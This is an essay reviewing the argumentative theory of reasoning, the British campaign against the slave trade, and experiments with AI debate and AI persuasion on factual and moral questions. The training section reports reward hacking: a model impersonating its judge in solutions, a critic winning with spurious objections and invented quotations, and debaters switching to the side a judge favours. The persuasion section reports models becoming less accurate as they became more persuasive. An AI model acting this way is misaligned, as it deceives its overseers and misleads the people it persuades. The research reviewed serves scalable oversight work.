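Most moral argument takes place among friends and relatives, with no teacher or moderator. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, tested what they call the moral argument theory, which describes how such conversations might change a whole country's opinions. Nearly everyone accepts harm, violence, unfairness and restrictions on liberty as reasons against something. Appeals to purity, loyalty or authority matter mainly to conservatives. If one side of an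 issue is easier to defend with widely accepted arguments, people who discuss the issue should switch to that side slightly more often than they leave it. Over many years, these small differences could add up to a large change.

To measure this advantage, the researchers asked people which kinds of argument could justify each side of an issue. Of the four widely accepted kinds, they took the share that supported "yes" and subtracted the share that supported "no". If someone thinks harm and fairness support "yes" and only liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Liberals and conservatives gave very similar answers (a correlation of 0.92), so people weren't simply crediting their own side with more arguments.

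Across 27 moral questions in a long-running American election survey, opinions with a bigger advantage gained support faster (a correlation of 0.61). The same research group had previously used this measure to predict how opinions would change from one round of a poll to the next, which is impressive because changes in opinion are much harder to predict than to explain afterwards.

The 2022 study also tested whether discussion drives the change. If it does, people who often talk about politics should be more likely to hold the advantaged opinion than those who rarely do. Among liberals, an increase of one standard deviation in how often people discussed politics multiplied the odds of holding that opinion by 1.13. If 60 per cent of liberals who talk about politics an average amount hold the advantaged opinion, about 63 per cent of those who talk that much more would hold it. The effect was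 larger on issues where the advantage was larger. Among conservatives, one survey showed no effect and the other showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The theory predicts little effect on conservatives, since they also accept the kinds of argument that favour the other side.

These surveys can't show that the conversations came before the opinions. People reported only once how often they discussed politics in general, and committed liberals may talk about politics more and also hold more of the typical liberal opinions. Eriksson and colleagues controlled for education, age and media use, among other things, but acknowledge that some other factor might explain the result.

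Even if the theory is right, it explains why some opinions prevail but doesn't show that they should. An argument spreads because most listeners already accept its premises, just as a correct answer spreads in a group that shares the concepts needed to recognise it. In a society where everyone cared mainly about purity and obedience, the same process would favour very different opinions.

### Britain and the slave trade

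Mercier and Sperber's most ambitious example is the British campaign against the slave trade. Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade in the late eighteenth century. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* recounts that the trade's defenders claimed life in Africa was so hard that most captives were glad to leave, and that abolition would ruin cities such as Liverpool. Few people in Britain knew enough about Africa or the West Indies to contradict them.

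Abolitionists began by pointing out that Britons were proud of their liberty and their Christianity, yet ran a trade that violated both. The historian Seymour Drescher considers this inconsistency the main force behind popular support for abolition. But the moral argument was rather abstract and left the economic objections unanswered, so the campaigners gathered evidence. Thomas Clarkson travelled around England for years collecting facts about the trade. Former slavers described what they had witnessed, and freed slaves published their life stories.

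William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, took some of his premises from his opponents. These opponents relied heavily on Edward Long's *History of Jamaica*, which said that slaves who did the least or easiest work had the most children. Wilberforce replied that if owners were less brutal, the slave population would sustain itself and planters would not need to import more slaves. This argument could persuade a listener who cared nothing for the slaves. In 1792 three-quarters of the House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually, and in 1807 both houses voted to abolish it.

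The campaign fits the argumentative theory well. The abolitionists started from what their audience already believed, and they had to find better evidence to answer their opponents' objections. But much of the dispute was about facts, such as how captives lived on the ships and what abolition would cost. Many Britons may have kept their moral beliefs and learned that the slave trade violated them. That is still moral progress, but this kind depends on questions whose answers can be checked.

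Mercier and Sperber contrast the campaign with Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal while owning nearly two hundred slaves. In his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Jefferson argued that emancipation would lead to a war of extermination between the races. He also claimed that black people were inferior, often presenting judgments of taste as observations. He proposed educating young black people, separating them from their parents and sending them to Africa. For Mercier and Sperber, this shows what a brilliant man's reasoning can produce when he uses it only to justify what he already wants. They note that others found slavery harder to excuse. Benjamin Franklin freed his slaves during his lifetime, and George Washington arranged in his will for his to be freed.

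The contrast between solitary and public reasoning is imperfect, because Jefferson published his arguments and they spread. Mercier and Sperber themselves quote a description of him as the "intellectual godfather" of a later school of racist pseudo-science. They could reply that his readers shared his prejudices and so had little reason to check his claims. That is probably true, but it means that the result of a public argument depends heavily on who gets to take part, and enslaved people had no vote in Virginia or Britain.

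### Did the arguments end the trade?

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that the abolitionists had help from "other factors, from economy to international politics". Historians have argued for decades about how much these factors mattered. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against the slave system once it had become less useful to the British economy. Drescher later replied that the trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it. If he is right, economic self-interest can't explain the ban, and moral persuasion becomes a more likely cause.

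Politics clearly affected the timing of abolition. The Commons had accepted the case for gradual abolition by 1792, but the Lords delayed, and fear of revolutionary France then discredited radical causes in Britain. In 1806 the abolitionists persuaded Parliament to stop British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, largely by presenting this as a way to weaken wartime rivals. The moral case was much the same in 1807 as in 1792, so it can't explain why the trade lasted another fifteen years.

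Other historians, among them C. L. R. James in *The Black Jacobins* (1938), treat the resistance of enslaved people as central. In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, began a revolt that led to the independence of Haiti. Another large revolt broke out in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted to abolish slavery itself in most of the empire. Revolts made slavery more dangerous and expensive to maintain, which could sway a politician who had never accepted the moral argument. They were also evidence for that argument, since it was hard to claim that people were content in slavery while they were risking their lives to escape it.

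These explanations are compatible, and we can't measure how much each contributed from a single historical case. The campaign shows that moral argument can mobilise a great many people against a profitable practice, but not that argument would have been enough without the war, the revolts and the changing economy.

Mercier and Sperber's choice of case is also a problem. The abolitionists' success looks like a success for reasoning because nearly everyone now agrees that they were right, but campaigners have also used books, statistics and public lectures to win support for terrible policies. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists persuaded many American states to pass laws allowing forced sterilisation. Kumar and May give a more personal example of moral progress, Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for its hatred of gay people, after friendly arguments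 with strangers on Twitter. Her story shows that argument can help someone leave an extreme group, but arguments have also led other people to join such groups.

In a fairer test, researchers would choose historical debates without regard to who won, and judges would decide which side had the better arguments before learning the outcome. Strimling and his colleagues came closest to this by making predictions in advance. But they only had to establish which arguments most people would accept, which is much easier than establishing which arguments are good.

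## Experiments with AI debate on questions that have known answers

In experiments on AI debate, researchers can choose questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, then check whether the judge sided with the right debater. They can't rerun the campaign against the slave trade with its outcome hidden in this way.

### How a weak judge could check a strong debater

In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, the debaters have to narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test a thousand. Alice, one of the AI systems, says there are 169 primes up to 1,000. The true figure is 168, with 95 in the lower half of the range and 73 in the upper. The rules require Alice to give a figure for each half, and if her two figures add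 up to 169, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob, the other system, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, perhaps 667. Alice says it is prime, the judge finds that it is 23 × 29, and Bob wins. If Alice had given correct figures from the start, Bob would have had no error to point to.

Irving and colleagues describe the judge as a function H. If argument x convinces the judge that the answer to question q is yes, then H(q, x) = 1. A single advocate can win whenever

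there is some x for which H(q, x) = 1

An advocate who faces an opponent needs more:

there is some x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

A misleading argument may meet the first condition, but it fails the second if the opponent can find a reply that exposes it. With one advocate, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

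The researchers call this an analogy because people aren't reliable algorithms. They worry in particular about belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no effective reply.

Their one formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time, even though the liar could argue for whichever wrong digit worked best. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, so every move gave the judge true evidence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the result promising and asked whether truth would still have an advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people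 could judge debaters much more persuasive than themselves.

### How the experiments differ from a group discussion

In most later experiments, the AI systems argue in words. Researchers typically take a question with one right and one wrong answer, assign each answer to a different system, and have the two argue for about three rounds before the judge chooses. In consultancy, only one system argues, and researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time.

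Debate divides the work much as Ella and Dick did with their bridge. The judge only has to evaluate arguments, and if the argumentative theory is right, people are better at that than at producing them.

A group discussion is more flexible than a debate, though. Some groups that solved the four-card problem reached an answer that none of their members had started with, which a judge choosing between two fixed answers can't do. A student whose groupmates have refuted her answer can drop it and help the rest, whereas a debater has to keep defending its answer. The judge also has little chance to argue back. In some experiments judges can question the debaters, but in others they only read, and an objection that neither debater raises goes unanswered.

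In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Experimenters assign sides so that someone defends the false answer. This may make debate look more effective than it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect described in its title, and if it also holds for factual questions, the debater with the false answer is at a disadvantage. Assigning sides also makes consultancy a weak baseline, because people who ask an AI system for advice don't normally get an adviser told to mislead them half the time.

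Early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people didn't help human judges answer questions about long passages of text. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters who could see a passage hidden from the judge, and Akbir Khan and colleagues got similar results with AI debaters in 2024. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many errors in the human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves, so some of the benefit came from finding the right quotation. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when no information was hidden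 from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting an AI judge answer the question directly.

### People with opinions about COVID-19

None of those experiments examined judges' prior beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged the truth of 121 claims about the disease that experts had checked against scientific articles. A typical claim might be that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones, which someone who believes in masks could easily get wrong.

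In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could question both copies. In another 448, the judge questioned a single GPT-4o consultant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Judges and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
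| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that final scores were higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance. Debate raised both groups' scores by about 7 points from their first answers. About half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy lowered the mainstream group's scores.

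The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else on these claims, despite their general outlook. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can correct entrenched errors than one might expect from how the researchers chose participants.

In the consultancy sessions, people judged one argument at a time. When a judge had started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75 per cent of judges switched. When the judge had been right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 51 per cent switched. Judges were somewhat sensitive to which case was better, but far less so than the students with the bat-and-ball problem, who never gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Unlike the price of the ball, a claim about masks can't be checked in one's head.

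Compared with consultancy, debate mainly helped judges keep answers that were already correct. In the mainstream group, the reported percentages imply that judges gave up 36 per cent of their correct first answers after consultancy and 13 per cent after debate. They corrected just over 40 per cent of their wrong answers under either procedure. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) warns that language models may suppress people's epistemic vigilance when users accept their output without scrutiny. Adding a second system that argues against the first seems to restore some of that vigilance.

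After a debate, judges corrected 62 per cent of the wrong answers they had been unsure of, but only 33 per cent of those they had been very sure of. Confident people had been no harder to persuade on the puzzle about Paul and Linda, since a proof can overcome confidence more easily than a set of citations can.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. For each, they wrote a true and a false general view, and ten pairs of more specific statements that fitted them. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Roughly half of the judges for each procedure started with the false general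 view. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the specific statements, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges read the debate.

The experiment had 507 participants across five procedures. Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3 per cent) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6 per cent) afterwards (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

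This supports the earlier result, but the gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. The debate group started well below half, perhaps by bad luck, and some of its members might have done better on any second attempt. The consultancy group started ten points higher. The two groups' final scores differ by less than 9 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts in each subject check them.

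Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value for this result was 1.0, so it is no evidence that the benefit of a debate carries over to a new question. Carro and colleagues suggest that it did carry over, because this group ended up about as accurate as the people who answered the question under debate. But the similar final scores don't support this either, since the uncertainty on the difference between them runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

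The researchers also had some judges discuss the debate afterwards, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. These judges' accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent when they read the debate, though the gain was no longer significant after correction. After they had talked for three to ten minutes, it was 62.2 per cent. Discussion had greatly improved performance on the four-card problem, but it did not improve accuracy here. This is consistent with the argumentative theory, because the judges had just read arguments for both sides, presumably knew too little about the subject to add to them, and could not prove the answer to one another.

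Combining the judges' separate verdicts worked better than having them talk. With each judge's vote weighted by confidence, the share of correct group verdicts rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. These figures come from a reanalysis of existing judgments, so the result would be worth testing again with new judges.

### AI systems as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer an AI system gives during training, so another AI system would often have to do it. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without being told to hold any particular belief.

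| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. The models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so debate could add little, and the false side could mislead them. Rahman and colleagues had better results. Every kind of AI judge they tried did better with debate than with consultancy. After a debate, GPT-4o judges that imitated particular people reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, and human judges reached 70.1 per cent.

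Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges a false general view to start from. After debate, these judges' accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 4 to 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is hard to tell how much this shows about changing one's mind, because the models may just have followed their instructions differently. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

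Panels of seven AI judges then discussed the debates. Accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent when all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when the panel mixed models and personas. Both kinds of panel began with four judges on one side and three on the other, so initial disagreement wasn't enough to make discussion useful. In the panels of copies, minority judges gave way to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Copies of one model presumably share blind spots, though the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

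Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge and whether the judge's verdicts would be accurate enough to use as rewards in training. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model acts as critic and says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. All three can see the whole problem.

The judge did better with a critic than with the solver alone for three of the five pairs of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's later account, reports accuracy gains of 10.8 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.9 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and 7.6 for the larger of two Qwen pairs. The smaller Qwen pair and OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed no reliable gain on these problems. The team later added mathematics problems, on which two of three pairs improved. But the gpt-oss judge did just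 as well on mathematics when it saw only the solution, so the critic had only undone the harm caused by the solver's defense of itself.

Debate helped with the programming and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When the gpt-oss judge was given only the solver's side, it did its own checking in 82 per cent of the verdicts it got right. With a critic added, that share fell to 31 per cent, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. People can make a similar mistake when they defer to the most confident member of a group.

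Even the judges that improved depended heavily on the critic. On programming problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (a measure of how many cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong about the harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judge's improvement was "just rubber stamping".

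One commenter objected that a critic that is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the method is just a more elaborate way of grading answers. The researchers agreed that the method isn't adversarial, but they think it makes the comparison fairer because neither system has to defend something it would not endorse.

### Training AI systems through debate

Training is a harder test than a single debate because a model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses rather than to answer correctly. Researchers call this reward hacking.

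In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without an answer key. Before training was a third complete, about 90 per cent of the solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. The model's rewards kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell.

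In the debate version, the same model also played a critic called Bob, who attacked the solutions of the solver, Alice. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a fraction r of the votes went to Alice, she received a reward of r and Bob received 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded Alice from the answer key. Debate therefore closed

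(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

or a little under half of the gap. The researchers care more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. On questions without an answer key, nobody would know when performance had begun to fall and it was time to stop.

Bob didn't become an honest adviser, though. The researchers told him to confirm correct solutions, but his rewards favoured objecting, so he quibbled over the wording of problems. Without a word limit, he wrote at such length that the judge sided with him almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by another team, in which solutions also became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

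Kenton and colleagues then rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whichever it was. Bob learned this only slowly, although in a separate test Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The ability to show others the right answer, one of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability, seems to be separate from the ability to recognize it.

It isn't clear how much the critic needs to improve during training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training a model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and critiques for 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, then used a weaker judge's scores to select among them. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. But in preliminary training runs by Kenton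 and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave little or no benefit. Training lasts much longer than Arcadia Alignment's selection process, so a solver may have time to learn to get past a critic that never changes.

### Do AI debates support the argumentative theory?

The experiments with human judges support what the theory says about listeners. People who read or hear both sides can tell to some extent which has the better case, even on subjects they know little about, but they do much better on problems where they can check the answer. The great majority of people at the French science fair were right after discussing logic problems. After AI debates about facts, 70 per cent of answers were right in one experiment and 58 per cent in the other, where guessing would give 50.

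Experiments with AI judges can test the general claim that one-sided advocates are useful to a listener who evaluates them, though they can't show how human reasoning evolved. The evidence for this claim is weaker than it looks, because the critics that helped Elasky's judges were free to agree with the solver. Their success shows that a second opinion is valuable, but it doesn't show that bias is useful, as the argumentative theory's explanation of myside bias requires. Kenton and colleagues did reward one-sidedness and got good results, but they had no honest critic for comparison because the one they told to be honest soon learned to object to everything.

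If the theory is right, there should also be a benefit from letting each side answer the other's objections. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and that further rounds added nothing. Letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference in their early tests. Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage in letting Alice reply to Bob when the judge was competent, but her reply did help when they restricted the judge so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Replies may therefore help mainly listeners who can't check the first objection on their own.

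Developers have since released stronger models than any of the debaters in these experiments. A stronger debater should be better at finding mistakes, but also better at making a wrong answer sound right, and it isn't obvious which will matter more if the judge doesn't also improve. As long as the questions have known answers, researchers can find out by repeating the experiments with each new model.

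## Experiments with AI argument on moral and subjective questions

Irving and colleagues suggested from the start that researchers should also test debate on questions of value. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held AI debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. These questions had no answer key, so they couldn't measure the judge's accuracy. Instead, they measured persuasion by which side the judge chose, and had another AI system rate the quality of the arguments.

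They first put 300 questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded. This roughly showed what each model "believed", but it also removed the dilemmas on which models changed their answers, where argument might have been most useful. The models then debated one another, with three turns each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner, so the experiment had no human participants.

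Debaters won more often when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. In every scenario that set obeying the law against keeping a promise, for example, the models put the law first. If the judge did too, whoever argued for the law had an advantage unrelated to honesty. The judge also chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were debating, and the researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part.

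The quality ratings showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 compared arguments that a single model had written for each side of a question, and tended to rate those against that model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. The researchers had no way to tell which measure to trust, whereas on a factual question they could have checked whether the winning arguments or the highly rated ones led to the right answer.

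Some faults can be detected without knowing the right answers. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models, although speaking order does not affect which side is right. Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write at the same time in their 2026 experiments on factual claims.

When the researchers described the judge as likely to disagree with a model, then let the model choose which side to argue, it also often switched to the side the judge was likely to favor. If debaters could choose their own answers to a moral question, as Irving and colleagues proposed, both might choose the answer the listener already believes.

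### AI systems discussing dilemmas with one another

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used real-life quarrels from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 1,000 posts on which readers had disagreed strongly. Pairs of models gave verdicts on who was to blame, explained their reasons, and responded to each other for up to four rounds. The researchers measured agreement, changes of verdict and the values the models cited.

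When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of the 1,000 cases and Gemini in 412. The two models first disagreed and then reached agreement in 290 cases, so at least 284 of those ended with GPT-4.1's original verdict. But when the models answered one after the other, GPT-4.1 readily adopted the previous speaker's verdict. Its verdicts therefore probably depended on the procedure and not only on which argument was better.

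Models that ended up agreeing also began citing more of the same values. They may have accepted each other's reasons or only adopted each other's wording.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI groups become more utilitarian, as Keshmirian had found with human groups. For each of six models, two or three copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. On dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly on dilemmas with less direct harm, such as flipping a switch.

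The researchers also used questionnaires that separate concern for consequences from concern for rules. Human groups had become more sensitive to consequences, but the AI groups became less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between strangers and people close to them, depending on the model.

The copies presumably began with nearly the same opinions and knowledge, and the argumentative theory predicts that discussion will go badly in such a group.

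### Helping people find common ground

People who can't agree on a principle can sometimes agree on a policy. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States. The rules once weighed time on the waiting list and expected years of life, the same two considerations that divide the imaginary hospital committee. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and whether it ignored medical urgency. A process that took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation produced a new formula with ten variables.

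Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground in minutes. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reach mutual understanding through communication. It works as follows:

1. Each member of the group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements of the group's view.
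3. A second model predicts how each member would rank these statements.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the statements that come out on top.
5. The members vote on them and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people, measuring satisfaction with the statements and agreement within groups. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, people preferred the AI system's statement to a human mediator's in 56 per cent of cases, a fairly modest preference, since 50 per cent would mean none. Disagreement fell in groups that used the system but not in groups that talked without a mediator.

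A system that selects statements for their predicted approval may favour vague ones. The hospital committee's members might all endorse "both waiting time and years of life matter", but they would still have to decide who gets the kidney. People's own opinions also changed, and in a sample chosen to represent the British population, separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics. If people had only been conforming to their own group's majority, groups with different majorities would probably have moved in different directions. Perhaps some arguments appealed to most people who read them, or perhaps the system's drafts favoured one side.

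*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. In a group that aims at agreement, a member with a good but unpopular objection may be under pressure to drop it. The Habermas Machine seems to guard against this partly, because its revised statements gave minority opinions a greater weight than their share of the group.

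Another proposal is to have AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that people must otherwise keep reading, writing and returning to a discussion, which limits how many can take part. Using representatives might be a good way to find an acceptable policy, but it is less promising for moral reflection, because a person doesn't necessarily hear the good objections her representative hears.

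AI systems can also join a discussion as members. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) asked 217 university students whether a driverless car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or choose at random. The students discussed this for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were all human. In the others, the third member was an AI system, either supportive or contrarian, and the two students didn't know it was an AI. The researchers measured the quality of reasons by the share of a student's claims that included a reason or a qualification. This share averaged 86 per cent with the supportive AI system, 77 per cent with the contrarian one and 76 per cent in the all-human groups.

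The contrarian helped less than one might expect, given that it gave students something to argue against. However, the measure only tracks whether people give reasons and doesn't assess how good those reasons are. Students' final choices depended mainly on their initial views, whichever kind of group they were in.

Some researchers have measured only what participants thought of the experience. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people who discussed ethics in groups run by an AI system said the system kept them on topic and on time. This is useful for designing a course, but it isn't evidence that anyone's moral views improved.

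### AI systems that argue for one side

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o and judged them again. The researchers had instructed one version to reason from moral rules and the other from consequences. They measured persuasion by scoring people's commitment to rules and to good outcomes separately.

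Both versions persuaded people. Afterwards, the average person who had talked to the rule-based version was more committed to moral rules than about 82 per cent of those who had talked to the consequence-based version (d = 0.90). Two weeks later, the figure was about 70 per cent (d = 0.53). The consequence-based version had a similar effect in the opposite direction, and it faded less. Because either principle could persuade people who heard only its side, a change of mind in this experiment is weak evidence of which principle has the better arguments.

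Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint of a nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. On average, lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and strict ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still there two weeks later.

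The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, so some of the shift could have happened without it. The cases that people discussed with a neutral chatbot are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle, at 5.4. The researchers report further analyses that rule this explanation out.

People in such experiments may not be responding to arguments at all. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice swayed them even when it gave no reasons. This casts doubt on the hope that listeners demand good reasons before changing their minds, though people may defer more on an artificial dilemma than on a question they care about.

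Several studies have tested whether such effects extend from survey answers to behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on both attitudes and actions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), however, participants talked to ChatGPT, another person or nobody, then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The results may differ because an adviser who helps someone think about a donation isn't necessarily trying to increase it.

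Persuasion may also depend on people giving an argument their full attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares a covert campaign with a single open conversation about the same kind of proposal. The researchers estimate that the eight-week campaign would change the vote by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The open conversation shifted support by about 21 points.

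### Are the more persuasive arguments also the more accurate ones?

Political questions usually combine values with facts, and researchers can check the facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, in conversations across 707 political issues. They measured persuasion by how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale, and they checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. On average, a conversation moved people by 9.4 points.

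Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive instruction. It worked better than simply telling the model to be persuasive (10.6 points compared with 8.3), while telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well. So the models seem to have changed political opinions largely through factual claims, much as campaigners against the slave trade did when they collected evidence about the ships.

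But the models became less accurate when they followed this instruction. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The table shows how some other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
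| Having open models send whichever reply a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling a large open model to make up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

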